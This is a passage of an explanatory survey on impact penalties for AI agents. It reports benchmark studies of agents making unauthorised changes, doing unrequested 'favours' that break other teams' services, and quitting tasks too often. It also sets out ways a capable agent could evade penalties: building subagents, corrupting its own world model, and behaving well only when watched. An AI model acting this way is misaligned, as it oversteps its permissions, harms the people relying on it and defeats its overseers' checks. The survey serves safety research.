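A CoinRun agent that asks for help too late loses a coin. A *language-model agent* can do more damage because it acts on real files, mailboxes and bank accounts. It receives a request in ordinary language, chooses a *tool call* such as deleting a file or sending an email, reads the result, and then chooses another, continuing until it decides to stop.

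The gridworld penalties relied on things that a language-model agent lacks. Suppose someone asks the agent to move a customer database to a new server. Relative reachability needs a list of possible states. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer's state as what is on the screen plus its files, running programs and network status. Nobody could list every combination of these. Inaction rollouts need a simulator, but no simulator reliably predicts how a customer will react to an email. Doing nothing may also be unsafe, because if the agent stops halfway through the move, half of the records may be on a server that nobody uses yet.

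Designers of language-model agents have two advantages. Each tool call has a name and leaves a record, so a simple program can check it against a rule. Another language model can also judge a proposed call before the agent makes it. Designers can use either method to compute a penalty. They can also skip the calculation and write a norm into the agent's instructions or teach it in training.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

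*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents make unauthorised changes while doing ordinary office work. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers specified which changes the request permits, and a program checks every change the agent made against them. If someone asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, cancelling the whole series is a violation.

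Eleven models tried each task once. They reached the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2%. In about half of the runs with a violation, the change was visible to someone outside the organisation. The violation rate depended heavily on what made the task risky.

| Source of risk | Example of a violation | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Two emails fit the description, and the agent forwards one without asking | 38.8% |
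| Room for extra help | The agent answers a customer and also comments on an internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Look-alike target | The agent replies to an older, similar email | 7.8% |
| Knock-on effects | The agent moves a meeting and sends new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

The agents had written instructions to ask a short question whenever a request was ambiguous, so the first row measures how often they failed to follow them.

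Developers who compare models only by success rate would miss large differences in how often the models make unauthorised changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus both reached the goal in roughly 85% to 90% of runs, but Gemini made unauthorised changes in 5.5% of runs and Qwen in 25.9%.

The headline rate is a poor estimate of everyday risk because the researchers built a trap into every task. They also gave every violation equal weight, whether it was a needless comment on a ticket or a cancelled series. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. That is far lower than 15.2%, but still a lot for an agent that handles hundreds of requests a day.

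*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests whether agents break a rule when doing so would help them finish a task. Violations were rare overall, but making the forbidden shortcut more useful, or indispensable, raised the rate more than describing the task as higher-stakes did. That difference is mildly encouraging for penalties, since they work by changing what an agent gains from a shortcut.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

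*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, adapts attainable utility preservation to agents without computable Q-values, replacing those values with scores from *overseers*, which can be smaller language models that rate each proposed action. The main agent proposes a few actions and scores the usefulness of each, $U(s,a)$. The options always include a cautious baseline action, $a_0$. As in the original method, the penalty Δ adds up the absolute differences between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for the baseline, and the agent takes the action with the highest value of $U - \lambda\Delta$. Suppose a plan has a usefulness of 8 and the baseline 5. Two overseers give the plan 3 and 4, and the baseline 8 and 6. The plan's penalty is 5 + 2 = 7, so the agent chooses the baseline if λ is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

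Because the differences are absolute, the method also penalises actions that every overseer rates *above* the baseline. Turner and colleagues penalised gains because an agent can gain the power to resist correction, but that reason doesn't apply to an overseer's rating of, say, honesty. The method works best when overseers already like the baseline most.

The more important change is that nobody has to find the right penalty weight in advance. After each action, the controller receives a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing went wrong, and updates the weight:

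$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here α is the loss rate the designers will accept and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and each step with no loss lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen steps with no loss cancel one loss of 1, so λ has no net change when one step in twenty has a loss of 1.

The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. Over $T$ steps, the average loss equals α plus $(\lambda_T - \lambda_0)/(\eta T)$. Let $\bar\lambda$ be a weight so high that the agent always picks the baseline, which Overman and Bayati assume causes no loss. Above $\bar\lambda$, the weight can only fall, so it never climbs more than one step beyond that level. This gives

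$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}.$$

If $\bar\lambda$ is 1 and λ starts at 0, the limit in the example above is 16% after 100 steps and 6.1% after 1,000. The result holds for any sequence of situations, including one an adversary chooses. The useful range of penalty weights might be too narrow to find, but this is less of a concern here because the weight can move up and down as losses arrive.

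The guarantee requires overseers who rate every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline. If they can't tell a harmful action from the baseline, no weight will stop the agent from taking it. Someone also has to observe the losses, though Overman and Bayati show that random errors and bounded delays in reporting weaken the guarantee only gradually.

The guarantee covers a long-run rate, not any single action, and the weight rises only after something has gone wrong. A long clean record makes the agent less cautious. In the example, 200 clean steps lower λ by 1, which could remove the whole penalty just before the agent first gets a chance to delete the backups. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

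*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) argues that designers need to limit the probability that an agent deletes a database or wires a payment at any point during a task. Plaut and colleagues set the same stricter goal for agents that ask for help.

Overman and Bayati tested their controller on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that offer chances to lie, steal and hurt people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each watched for one kind of wrongdoing. The loss was the number of violations an action involved above the minimum among the available actions. The table shows averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

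| Method | Violation rate | Highest penalty weight | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

The violation rates came close to their targets. The loosest target cut violations by about two-fifths with no visible loss of reward, while the stricter targets reduced reward. The set-up made the controller's task easier because the baseline was whichever action involved the fewest violations. The agent therefore always had a known safe option, which an agent halfway through moving a database may not have. In a separate coding test, weaker models reviewed the work of a stronger and sometimes deliberately misaligned agent. The rate of bad changes again stayed near the target, but the agent solved fewer problems than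 it did without oversight.

### Why a penalty alone teaches an agent to do nothing

Overman and Bayati's controller filters an agent's choices without changing the agent. Developers can instead train the agent with a penalty so that it stops proposing forbidden actions.

A common way to train these agents is to have them attempt the same task several times and reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the scores are equal and the agent learns nothing. Penalizing broken rules makes the scores differ, but only by how many rules each attempt broke. On a hard task, the agent can then improve its score most easily by attempting less.

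Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the *inaction trap*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems, penalizing invalid steps but not rewarding finished proofs. Its success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs. The SafeLife agents with the heaviest penalties had also ended up doing almost nothing, even though they still had a task reward.

Their full recipe puts the penalty alongside several other ingredients:

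- The agent earns a reward for completing the task, which gives it a reason to keep acting.
- The penalty applies only to specific actions that a program can recognise, such as deleting a directory or phoning a bank before completing a required check. It never applies to a mere lack of progress.
- The agent earns a small credit for the corresponding good action, such as completing the check.
- A few scripted demonstrations show the agent that good action, since training can't reinforce something the agent never tries.
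- Once the agent reliably follows the rules, the trainers phase out the penalty and the credit.

One test shows how much the demonstrations matter. An agent could change a protected file only if it first read an access list and requested permission. Without permission, the tool reported success but changed nothing. Every method that used rewards alone never succeeded, because the agent never happened to read the list, but a single demonstration was enough to fix this.

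Li and Shi also tested the approach on TerminalBench, where an agent types commands into a real computer system inside a container. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on task success broke 3.71 rules per episode. With the penalty, it broke 0.66. It had not become passive, since it took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4. But the model solved only about one task in ten with or without the penalty. This is good evidence that a penalty can change how an agent works, but it doesn't show whether an agent that usually succeeds would improve in the same way.

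Rules helped much less when the hard part was understanding the customer. In simulated airline service, general rules such as confirming before each risky action led the agent to stop taking those actions. Rules based on the airline's own policies avoided this problem but did no better than training on task success alone. A forbidden refund could be identified from these rules, but not which of several permitted changes the customer wanted.

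Penalties from a copy of the agent's own model worked worse than penalties from a fixed rule. On a customer-service task, agents trained with the rule averaged 0.38 violations per episode late in training, while those trained with the model's penalties averaged 0.94 and never completed the task. The rule-trained agents succeeded 33% of the time on average, but the spread across three runs suggests that the agent learned the task in only one of them.

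Armstrong and Levinstein hoped their penalties would prevent harms that nobody had listed, whereas Li and Shi wrote out each forbidden action by hand. An agent trained with Li and Shi's penalty has no particular reason to avoid a destructive action that is missing from the list.

### Harmful favours

Another way to apply a penalty is to tell the agent about it. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied pairs of agents that worked on separate tasks in a shared codebase. Each agent could edit only its own files and had to ask a reviewer for changes to any others. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stopped responding. One agent then needed a change to a file that the other owned, and the owner could do that agent a *favour* by making the change without review.

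Nobody asked the agents to help each other, and they shared no reward. In the main experiment, which used four models, agents still did at least one favour in 58.8% of runs. Some favours broke services that belonged to absent teams. One agent raised a limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service, although it could have added a separate limit for the one service that needed it.

The experimenters tested a penalty on 200 tasks in which the obvious change would break something and a safe alternative existed. They told the two agents, both running GPT-6 Luna, that everyone would lose 10 points for each failing test from an absent team, and showed them the points lost so far. In two other conditions, the agents received test reports about earlier damage but no penalty. The basic report listed the files responsible, and the detailed one linked each failure to a specific edit.

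| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Basic test report | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Detailed test report | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The penalty halved the share of tasks with a harmful favour, but it also reduced cooperation, and the agent that needed help completed 70.5% of its tasks, down from 77.5%. Detailed reports prevented almost as much harm, and the agents in that condition completed 83.5% of their tasks.

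Some agents responded to the penalty by finding safer ways to help, such as creating a new role instead of widening everyone's access. Others stopped helping, and in one case the favour an agent withheld would have been harmless. Because the penalty came with repeated news about the damage, the experiment can't separate the effect of losing points from the effect of learning what had gone wrong.

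Two simpler measures eliminated favours. The first was an instruction in the prompt to make only the changes that the agent's own task needed, but this left agents stuck if they depended on someone else's file. The second was to keep the reviewer available throughout, and agents that needed a change then completed 93% of their tasks. In this set-up, at least, a working way to get permission was better than any of the penalties or rules at keeping agents both safe and useful.

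Training seems to matter too. In the main experiment, when the warm-up tasks contained no traps, 50% to 75% of the favours that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models did on risky tasks caused harm. None of Claude Sonnet 5.5's did, even without a penalty. Choudhury and colleagues didn't test why, but some models apparently already tend to make the narrower change.

### Permission to quit

Switching to the no-op partway through a task may leave it half-finished, but an agent can avoid this by recognising early that it shouldn't start. To encourage this, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, added a few sentences to an agent's instructions. The agent must quit if it can't rule out negative consequences from its possible next actions, needs more information to act safely, or knows too little to judge the consequences. It quits by explaining its concerns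 and ending the task.

The researchers tested 12 models on 144 scenarios in which the user's request was harmless but left out something important, such as which of two people should get access to a house. A language model simulated the tools, so nothing real was at risk, and another scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. On average, the prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17.

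| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three-quarters of its tasks and remained as helpful as before. The models had averaged only about 1.0 for helpfulness to begin with, so many of the tasks they quit would probably have gone badly. Bonagiri and colleagues also used scenarios designed to be hazardous, where stopping is often the right choice. The same prompt might annoy users much more in ordinary use, where an agent can rarely rule out every negative consequence of sending an email.

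The instruction is easy to add, so it is worth trying despite these doubts. However, no penalty enforces it, so its effect depends on whether the model follows it, and Llama 3.1 8B never quit. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5, the safest without the instruction, gained less from it than Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-4o.

### Which actions can't be taken back?

An agent could quit less often if it knew which actions called for caution. The Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools, already lets developers label their tools as read-only or destructive. The specification treats these labels as advisory, so an agent can ignore them.

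Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tried to train the appropriate habits into small models. They built a simulated office in which every tool is labeled according to whether it only computes something, reads data, makes a change that someone can correct later, or is *destructive*. They define a destructive action by its consequences, so sending an email counts because the sender can't make the recipients forget it. An agent should propose a destructive action and wait for the user to confirm it.

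A program checks whether the agent followed this rule, but the model learned mostly by imitating correct examples. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training, it took none, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%.

The habit didn't carry over to an online shop whose tools the model had never seen. There, the trained model was better at its tasks but worse at asking before it paid, cancelled an order or issued a refund. The table gives results for 547 shopping tasks.

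| Training | Tasks completed | Destructive actions without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 7 |
| Correct examples | 83% | 24 |
| Correct examples, with labels in the tool descriptions | 84% | 19 |
| Correct examples, plus cases where no offered tool fits | 74% | 64 |
| Correct examples, then training to prefer good actions over bad ones | 67% | 5 |

In an earlier version trained on less carefully filtered data, the number of unconfirmed actions reached 37. Three other small models showed the same pattern, taking one or two unconfirmed actions before training and between 6 and 45 afterwards.

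Kovalenko and Redchych think the model had learned to associate confirming with the names of the office tools rather than with what the tools did. Showing it the labels helped only slightly. The version in the last row was the most careful but completed the fewest tasks, much as it would have under a heavy penalty. The model learned caution in the situations it practised but lost some of its original caution in unfamiliar ones, where a conservative agent most needs it. Other trained norms could fail in the same way.

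An agent that causes damage may be able to help repair it. Li and colleagues asked people to compare 1,130 pairs of repair plans for computer accidents. People generally preferred a quick, narrowly targeted fix to a thorough one, so they might favour stopping a malicious program over wiping the whole disk. But two people judging the same pair often disagreed. Li and colleagues trained a model on these preferences and used it to choose among an agent's plans. In 50 test scenarios, the chosen plans beat the unaided agent's plans by 120 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons out of three.

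## Could a very capable agent satisfy the penalty and still do harm?

Most agents in these office and coding tests were only trying to finish a task, so a penalty mainly had to discourage careless shortcuts. A very capable agent is a harder case because the penalty formula only approximates harm. An agent that searches hard enough for a high total score may find plans that do a lot of harm but receive a low penalty.

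### An agent that builds another agent

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures what the agent itself could achieve. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) explains how an agent could get round this measure by building a second machine, a *subagent*, to act for it.

*Appendix*, a companion post, gives a simple example. A robot stands in a long corridor and earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designers use a single auxiliary reward of 1 point for getting to a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach.

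The robot starts two steps from an alcove and would need one more turn to teleport. With γ = 0.9, the auxiliary reward is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. It would be worth 0.81 one step closer and 0.66 one step further away, and the robot incurs a penalty for either change. If the penalty weight is high enough, the robot zigzags along the corridor to stay two steps from an alcove at all times. It reaches the blue button without ever gaining the power to teleport.

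Now suppose the robot has enough spare parts nearby to build a subagent. It stays two steps from the alcove while it works, so its own best route to the red button doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. The finished subagent walks to the alcove and teleports to the blue button, which takes three turns. If the zigzag walk takes 40 turns and building the subagent takes 20, the reward arrives 17 turns sooner, which makes it worth six times as much.

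Before switching the subagent on, the robot programs it to help or hinder the robot just enough to keep the auxiliary reward at 0.73 if the robot ever heads for the red button, and otherwise to act without restriction. After switching it on, the robot does nothing, so it never heads for the button and the subagent is never restricted in practice. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, a robot that always takes the no-op never incurs a penalty, whatever the subagent does.

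Whether the trick works depends on the baseline and on what the penalty counts.

| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in the state of the world | Evaded | Still works |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | Evaded | Still works |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | Evaded | Mostly evaded |

An inaction baseline is a world where the agent never acted, so the subagent's effects still count if the penalty measures the world directly, as Armstrong and Levinstein's does using billions of unrelated facts. A penalty on lost abilities also applies if the robot gives its only legs to an independent subagent, because the robot can no longer reach the red button.

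A penalty on gains is easier to evade, provided that the subagent doesn't take orders. If the robot could order it to press the red button, the subagent's abilities would count as the robot's own. The robot would still be penalized if the subagent set out to press the button by itself, because that would raise the robot's auxiliary value. But this penalty on pressing the button is weaker than the original penalty on being *able* to press it.

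Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine AUP, which is meant to limit power, more than they undermine relative reachability, which is meant to preserve options. Naiff and Goel add that greater power weakens reachability penalties too, because a powerful enough agent can make drastic changes and still reach most states. They also note that the agent could persuade a person to act for it instead of building a machine to do so.

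### Attempts to close the loophole

To fix this by including the subagent's abilities in the penalty, the designers would have to define a subagent in advance, which Armstrong argues is very hard. The robot could get the same result by setting a boulder rolling towards the blue button. A boulder has no abilities to count, since it can't decide to roll somewhere else, and a subagent with a fixed program has no more choice than the boulder. A commenter on the post also objected that an agent held responsible for everything others become able to do has a reason to stop people from becoming more capable.

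Turner's proposal to penalise an agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal was partly a response to such loopholes. Under this proposal, a subagent could keep the penalty low only by limiting the agent's ability to earn its own reward. Armstrong found a way round this too. Suppose the subagent takes ten turns to build. The agent programs it to wait one turn if it is finished on turn 10, and to start at once if it is finished on turn 11. Pausing construction for one turn then doesn't change when the subagent starts work, so the penalty for building instead of pausing is zero.

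Krakovna had a different objection to Turner's repair. It assumes that an AI causes catastrophes mainly by seeking power, and Krakovna wasn't convinced of that. For example, an AI designing new viruses in a laboratory would incur a penalty for reading biology textbooks, because they make it better at its task, but not for letting a virus escape, because that doesn't improve its ability to do the task.

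In general, an agent can evade any penalty on its future options by restricting those options itself, like the robot that blocked its own path to a red button. Turner broadly agreed with Armstrong about this, and in a comment on *Appendix* called the gap between an agent's measured and actual power "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". Turner still expected a better design to solve it, because researchers had fixed many earlier flaws in AUP.

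Armstrong worked out these cases by hand, so they are evidence that such plans exist but not that a trained agent would find them. Having many auxiliary rewards would make them harder to find. But the agent only needs a plan with a lower penalty than doing the job itself. It also doesn't need superhuman engineering, since a language-model agent can start another program with a single command. The stepwise baseline therefore seems a poor choice for any agent that can do this. An inaction baseline with a measure of the world's state is more robust, but the designers have to decide which facts about the world to measure.

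### Can a measure be objective, safe and useful?

That decision is central to Rohin Shah's argument that an impact measure can hardly be objective (independent of human values), safe against every catastrophe and useful all at once. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* quotes this argument.

Any two of the three goals of objectivity, safety and usefulness are easy to meet together, at least on paper. Using no penalty is objective and useful, and a penalty so large that the AI never acts is objective and safe. Using a complete account of human values would be safe and useful.

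Shah illustrates the difficulty with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. If people had valued human superiority at games above almost everything else, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. An objective measure gives AlphaGo the same score whatever people value, so if it has to prevent every catastrophe under every possible set of values, it must forbid AlphaGo in the real world too. The argument is convincing if the measure must meet that standard, but a measure might only need to be safe for people with the values they actually have, and nearly all of them would regard a deadly pandemic as a catastrophe.

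Shah gives a more practical example, an AI that designs a robot to care for elderly people. Suppose a measure gives this plan an impact of 50, because the robot would change millions of homes, and gives the release of a slow-spreading virus an impact of 40. Any limit that allows the robot also allows the virus. Turner proved that a useful range of penalty weights exists, assuming that every catastrophe scores at least ten times as high as any reasonable plan. Shah doubts that a measure with no information about values can guarantee such a gap.

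Turner replied that claims about all possible measures are risky, because people had wrongly thought earlier problems with impact measures were impossible to solve. Turner also argued that AUP can take account of people's wishes without a description of them. If people switch an agent off, it can no longer pursue any of its auxiliary goals. Suppose it has a 1% chance of being switched off if it does nothing and an 11% chance if it carries out a plan that people dislike. The plan then lowers the expected value of every auxiliary goal by about 10%, so AUP penalizes the plan.

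This gives the agent a reason to avoid upsetting people, but only if they can find out what it has done. Shah also thought that if AUP worked mainly because of this effect, it would be a way of learning human values rather than an objective measure. The effect also doesn't help when people want something drastic. For example, the penalty for deflecting an asteroid could still be too high even if the AI knew people wanted it deflected.

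Shah acknowledged having no proof and presented the argument mainly as a challenge that any new measure should answer. Most designers have answered it by dropping the first requirement. In the same discussion, Krakovna wrote that independence from values isn't very important in itself, as long as an impact measure is easier to build than a full account of values. Krakovna gave the example of the algorithm that inferred Alice's preferences from the state of a room and learned something like an impact measure with no further human input.

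Human values can enter through the variables that describe the world, the choice of auxiliary rewards or the weights on them, and designers can make mistakes in any of these. Lindner and colleagues note that AUP's auxiliary rewards could reflect how much people value different effects, but that the designers would then need rewards that are accurate across every state the agent might reach. Impact measures were meant to avoid much the same problem. Treating all changes as bad, however, can discourage good ones. In another of their examples, an AI finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job, and an impact penalty discourages it from doing so.

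### Small changes that add up

Even a good measure of each action's impact may not limit the agent's total impact. Suppose an agent drills for water. Finding water is worth 1 point, each hole has a 50% chance of success, and the penalty for each hole is 0.1. Drilling one more hole is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average. If the agent considers only future penalties, this calculation is the same after a hundred dry holes as before the first, so an unlucky agent keeps drilling.

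Turner's original version of AUP dealt with this by counting past penalties against any further action. After eight dry holes, the agent has 0.8 points of past penalties, and it expects to need two more holes, which would add another 0.2. Together these cancel the value of finding water, so the agent stops. The total of past penalties resets after a fixed period, which Turner suggested could be as long as a century.

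Agents can each stay within their own impact limit and still do harm as a group. Suppose all the fish in a lake will die if more than 1,000 farms draw water from it, and agents run the pumps at 2,000 farms. Each agent measures its impact by comparing the lake with how it would be if only that agent had done nothing. The fish would have died anyway, so the agent's measured effect on them is zero. Counting the whole loss against every agent doesn't help, because no single agent can save the fish by stopping. The farms would need a limit on the total water they draw, and someone to enforce it.

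The same weakness could affect Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison with a world where the AI never switches on. If the operators would otherwise have used another AI of the same design, the two worlds may be almost identical. Suppose every AI of this design would destroy the world, and the destroyed worlds would look much the same. Each AI's measured impact would then be low. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested having the AI ignore later attempts to switch it on, but that doesn't cover a similar AI belonging to someone else.

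The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that the worst outcomes will involve one unusually large impact. In a comment that *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes, he describes AI making the world change faster and faster until people no longer understand or control where it is going. They would then want AI to help them negotiate agreements and improve institutions, which are also large changes. Christiano asks in what sense the terrible outcomes have a higher objective impact than the intended ones. He thinks low impact makes more sense if people have agreed not to transform the world and mainly worry about doing so by accident, a situation he considers possible but unlikely.

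### When people rely on the agent

A penalty that makes an agent reluctant to act can be dangerous if people depend on its actions. Suppose an agent runs a hospital's oxygen pumps and earns 1 point for each step they run. If it stops, patients die. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, those deaths are part of the default outcome, so keeping the pumps running counts as a departure from it. If the penalty for that departure is 3 and the penalty weight is 0.5, pumping scores 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 and stopping scores 0, so the agent switches off the oxygen. A measure that counts only losses would avoid this mistake, because pumping preserves options, but it would also ignore gains in power.

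Unlike with the car on a winding road, the danger here may appear only after years of use. Stopping is safe on the first day, when hospital staff can still run the pumps by hand, but deadly once those staff have retired and the hospital has sold the manual equipment. A no-op that the designers tested when they installed the agent may therefore become unsafe even if the agent has not changed.

An inaction baseline from the start gives the agent a reason to keep pumping, since the patients are alive in the world where the hospital never installed the agent. But Naiff and Goel warn that an agent with an old baseline may try to reverse a change it made long ago, and so harm people who have since made decisions that depend on the change. Suppose an agent diverted a river ten years ago and people have built a town on the dry land. The town doesn't exist in the baseline world, so returning the river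 to its old course and flooding the houses would bring the real world closer to the baseline. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent compares a whole plan, over a limited period, with doing nothing for that period. The agent would then have a reason to undo changes it made during that period, but not older ones such as the river's diversion.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a default policy that experts know to be safe, such as one that keeps the pumps running until a person takes over. They acknowledge that writing such a policy takes time and isn't always feasible. They think this problem has to be solved before anyone uses impact penalties for tasks that need continuous control. The problem is likely to grow as agents improve, because people tend to rely more on systems that work well.

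### Does the agent adopt the penalty as its own aim?

So far we have assumed that the agent maximises its reward minus the penalty. Training may not produce such an agent. It adjusts the agent's parameters to make behaviour that scored well more likely, and many different internal rules can lead to the same behaviour during training.

Suppose a household robot loses points for breaking vases, and every vase in its training rooms is blue. A robot that avoids breaking vases and one that avoids bumping into blue things earn the same score, so the penalty doesn't determine which one training produces. But only the first would take care not to break a white vase. If someone was always checking during training, a robot that had learned to avoid breaking vases only when checked would also get a perfect score. Training has taught narrower habits than designers wanted to real agents, such as the CoinRun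 agents that ran to the wall instead of the coin and the office agent that asked for confirmation only with familiar tools.

Turner later rejected the assumption that a reward function specifies an agent's goal, and added warnings about it to earlier posts on AUP. In his view, reward shapes how an agent develops, but the agent doesn't necessarily want reward. This weakens both the case for penalties and the subagent objection, because a trained agent may not want to keep its impact low, and may not want to look for ways around the formula either. More varied training would help with the blue vases, but it wouldn't reveal whether an agent behaves well only under supervision.

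Designers can avoid relying on training by having a program calculate the penalty each time the agent considers an action, as Overman and Bayati's controller does. The penalty then applies whatever goals the agent has learned. But the program needs a prediction of what each action will do, and for a very capable agent, the best predictions may come from the agent itself.

### A penalty calculated from the agent's own beliefs

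Naiff and Goel point out that an agent has to use its own model of the world to estimate both the baseline and how far the world is from that baseline. If the model leaves out an effect, so does the penalty. A robot that doesn't know a cleaning fluid is poisonous will count pouring it into a pond as a small change.

Learning more doesn't always make the penalty more accurate. As the agent replaces its old concepts with new ones, a definition of low impact based on the old ones may stop matching what people mean by low impact. Naiff and Goel note that this happens to people too. For example, someone who loses their faith may stop thinking of private blasphemy as a serious act.

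The agent may also have an incentive to corrupt its own model. If it could make itself believe that building a dam has almost no impact, it could build the dam without a penalty. Naiff and Goel think this incentive is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because the false belief would help the agent achieve goals in the real world. The tampering works only if the agent calculates the penalty with the altered model. If it judges the whole plan beforehand with its current model, it will predict that the altered belief leads to a real dam, and will count the dam's full impact.

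Better prediction can cause problems even in an honest agent. An agent that can foresee how a drive to the shops will change next month's weather will act only if the penalty weight is very low. Lindner and colleagues warn that the penalty may then be too weak to prevent real damage, such as a hurricane, unless the measure can distinguish that damage from a harmless change in the weather.

People ignore effects they can't easily predict, but Krakovna worried in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* that an agent allowed to do the same might cause unpredictable effects on purpose. The easiest solution Krakovna could see was to limit how well the agent predicts the results of its actions, which would make it somewhat less useful. Lindner and colleagues reject that solution because an agent has to predict its side effects to avoid them. They would rather improve the impact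 measure by including information about which effects matter.

Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact, once the agent already has a good model of the world. This training could leave the world model unchanged, so the learned idea of impact would still fit it. But they warn that the agent might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, as language models do with reward models.

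### Does this research bring alignment closer?

In 2019, Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner's research but doubted that work on impact measures would lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment. Turner asked other researchers for their reasons for doubt, and in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* listed several that seemed reasonable. One was that knowing how to measure impact probably wouldn't help anyone give an AI the right values.

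The replies in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* mostly raised the concern that impact measures depend on what they are supposed to replace. The commenter Vaniver argued that splitting a problem in two helps only if the parts can be solved separately. Vaniver thought impact measures would probably be part of a solution to alignment, but that solving them alone wouldn't bring that solution closer. Daniel Filan suspected that designers would need to describe the world in nearly the same terms that people use to judge it. Getting that description would take as much human input as learning people's values, so designers could instead learn the values and use them directly. Filan called this more an impression than a belief.

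Wei Dai considered the more modest aim of preventing only catastrophes. An AI that met this standard could still do a lot of lesser harm, so it wouldn't be safe to use for ordinary goals such as inventing a better product. People would have to reserve it for work important enough to justify that harm, such as reducing the risk of human extinction.

*Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* replies that some critics blame impact penalties for failing to do things they were never meant to do. This is a fair answer to the complaint that a penalty doesn't teach an AI human values, since a penalty can be useful without doing that. It is a weaker answer to Filan, who is concerned that nobody can design such a penalty without first solving the harder problem.

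Another critic preferred quantilisers and other forms of mild optimisation as a backup. An agent with an impact penalty still searches as hard as it can for the best score, so a small error in the penalty could make it behave worse than it would with no penalty. A quantiliser searches less hard, but it might carelessly cause a disaster that a low-impact agent would take care to avoid.

Krakovna thought the most informative next step was to test impact measures in worlds more complicated than gridworlds. Turner and colleagues did this in SafeLife the following year, and Turner later cited such results as evidence that simple measures can work in complex environments. The results are good evidence that a penalty can protect fragile patterns without being given a list of them. But they have little bearing on the objections about very capable agents, because a SafeLife agent can't build a subagent,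 corrupt its own beliefs or persuade anyone to help it.

The later reviews are cautiously positive. Lindner and colleagues found unsolved problems with the baseline, the deviation measure and the penalty weight, but considered the approach promising. They also proposed that an agent with a high impact score ask its designer for feedback instead of losing reward. This requires less of the measure, because mistakes in the score would waste some of the designer's time or let some harmful plans through, but wouldn't alone determine what the agent does. Two years later, Naiff and Goel considered low impact a promising route to safety in the medium term and called for more work on world models.

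More recent work tends to treat low impact as one component among several. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep its off switch accessible, tell the truth, have a low impact and do its task. The low-impact objective uses a version of AUP that depends on the agent's beliefs about the world. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in a simple model of the decision to switch it off, even when it can't observe everything. Because keeping the off switch accessible is its own objective, ranked above low impact, the impact measure doesn't have to protect the switch indirectly by penalizing power.
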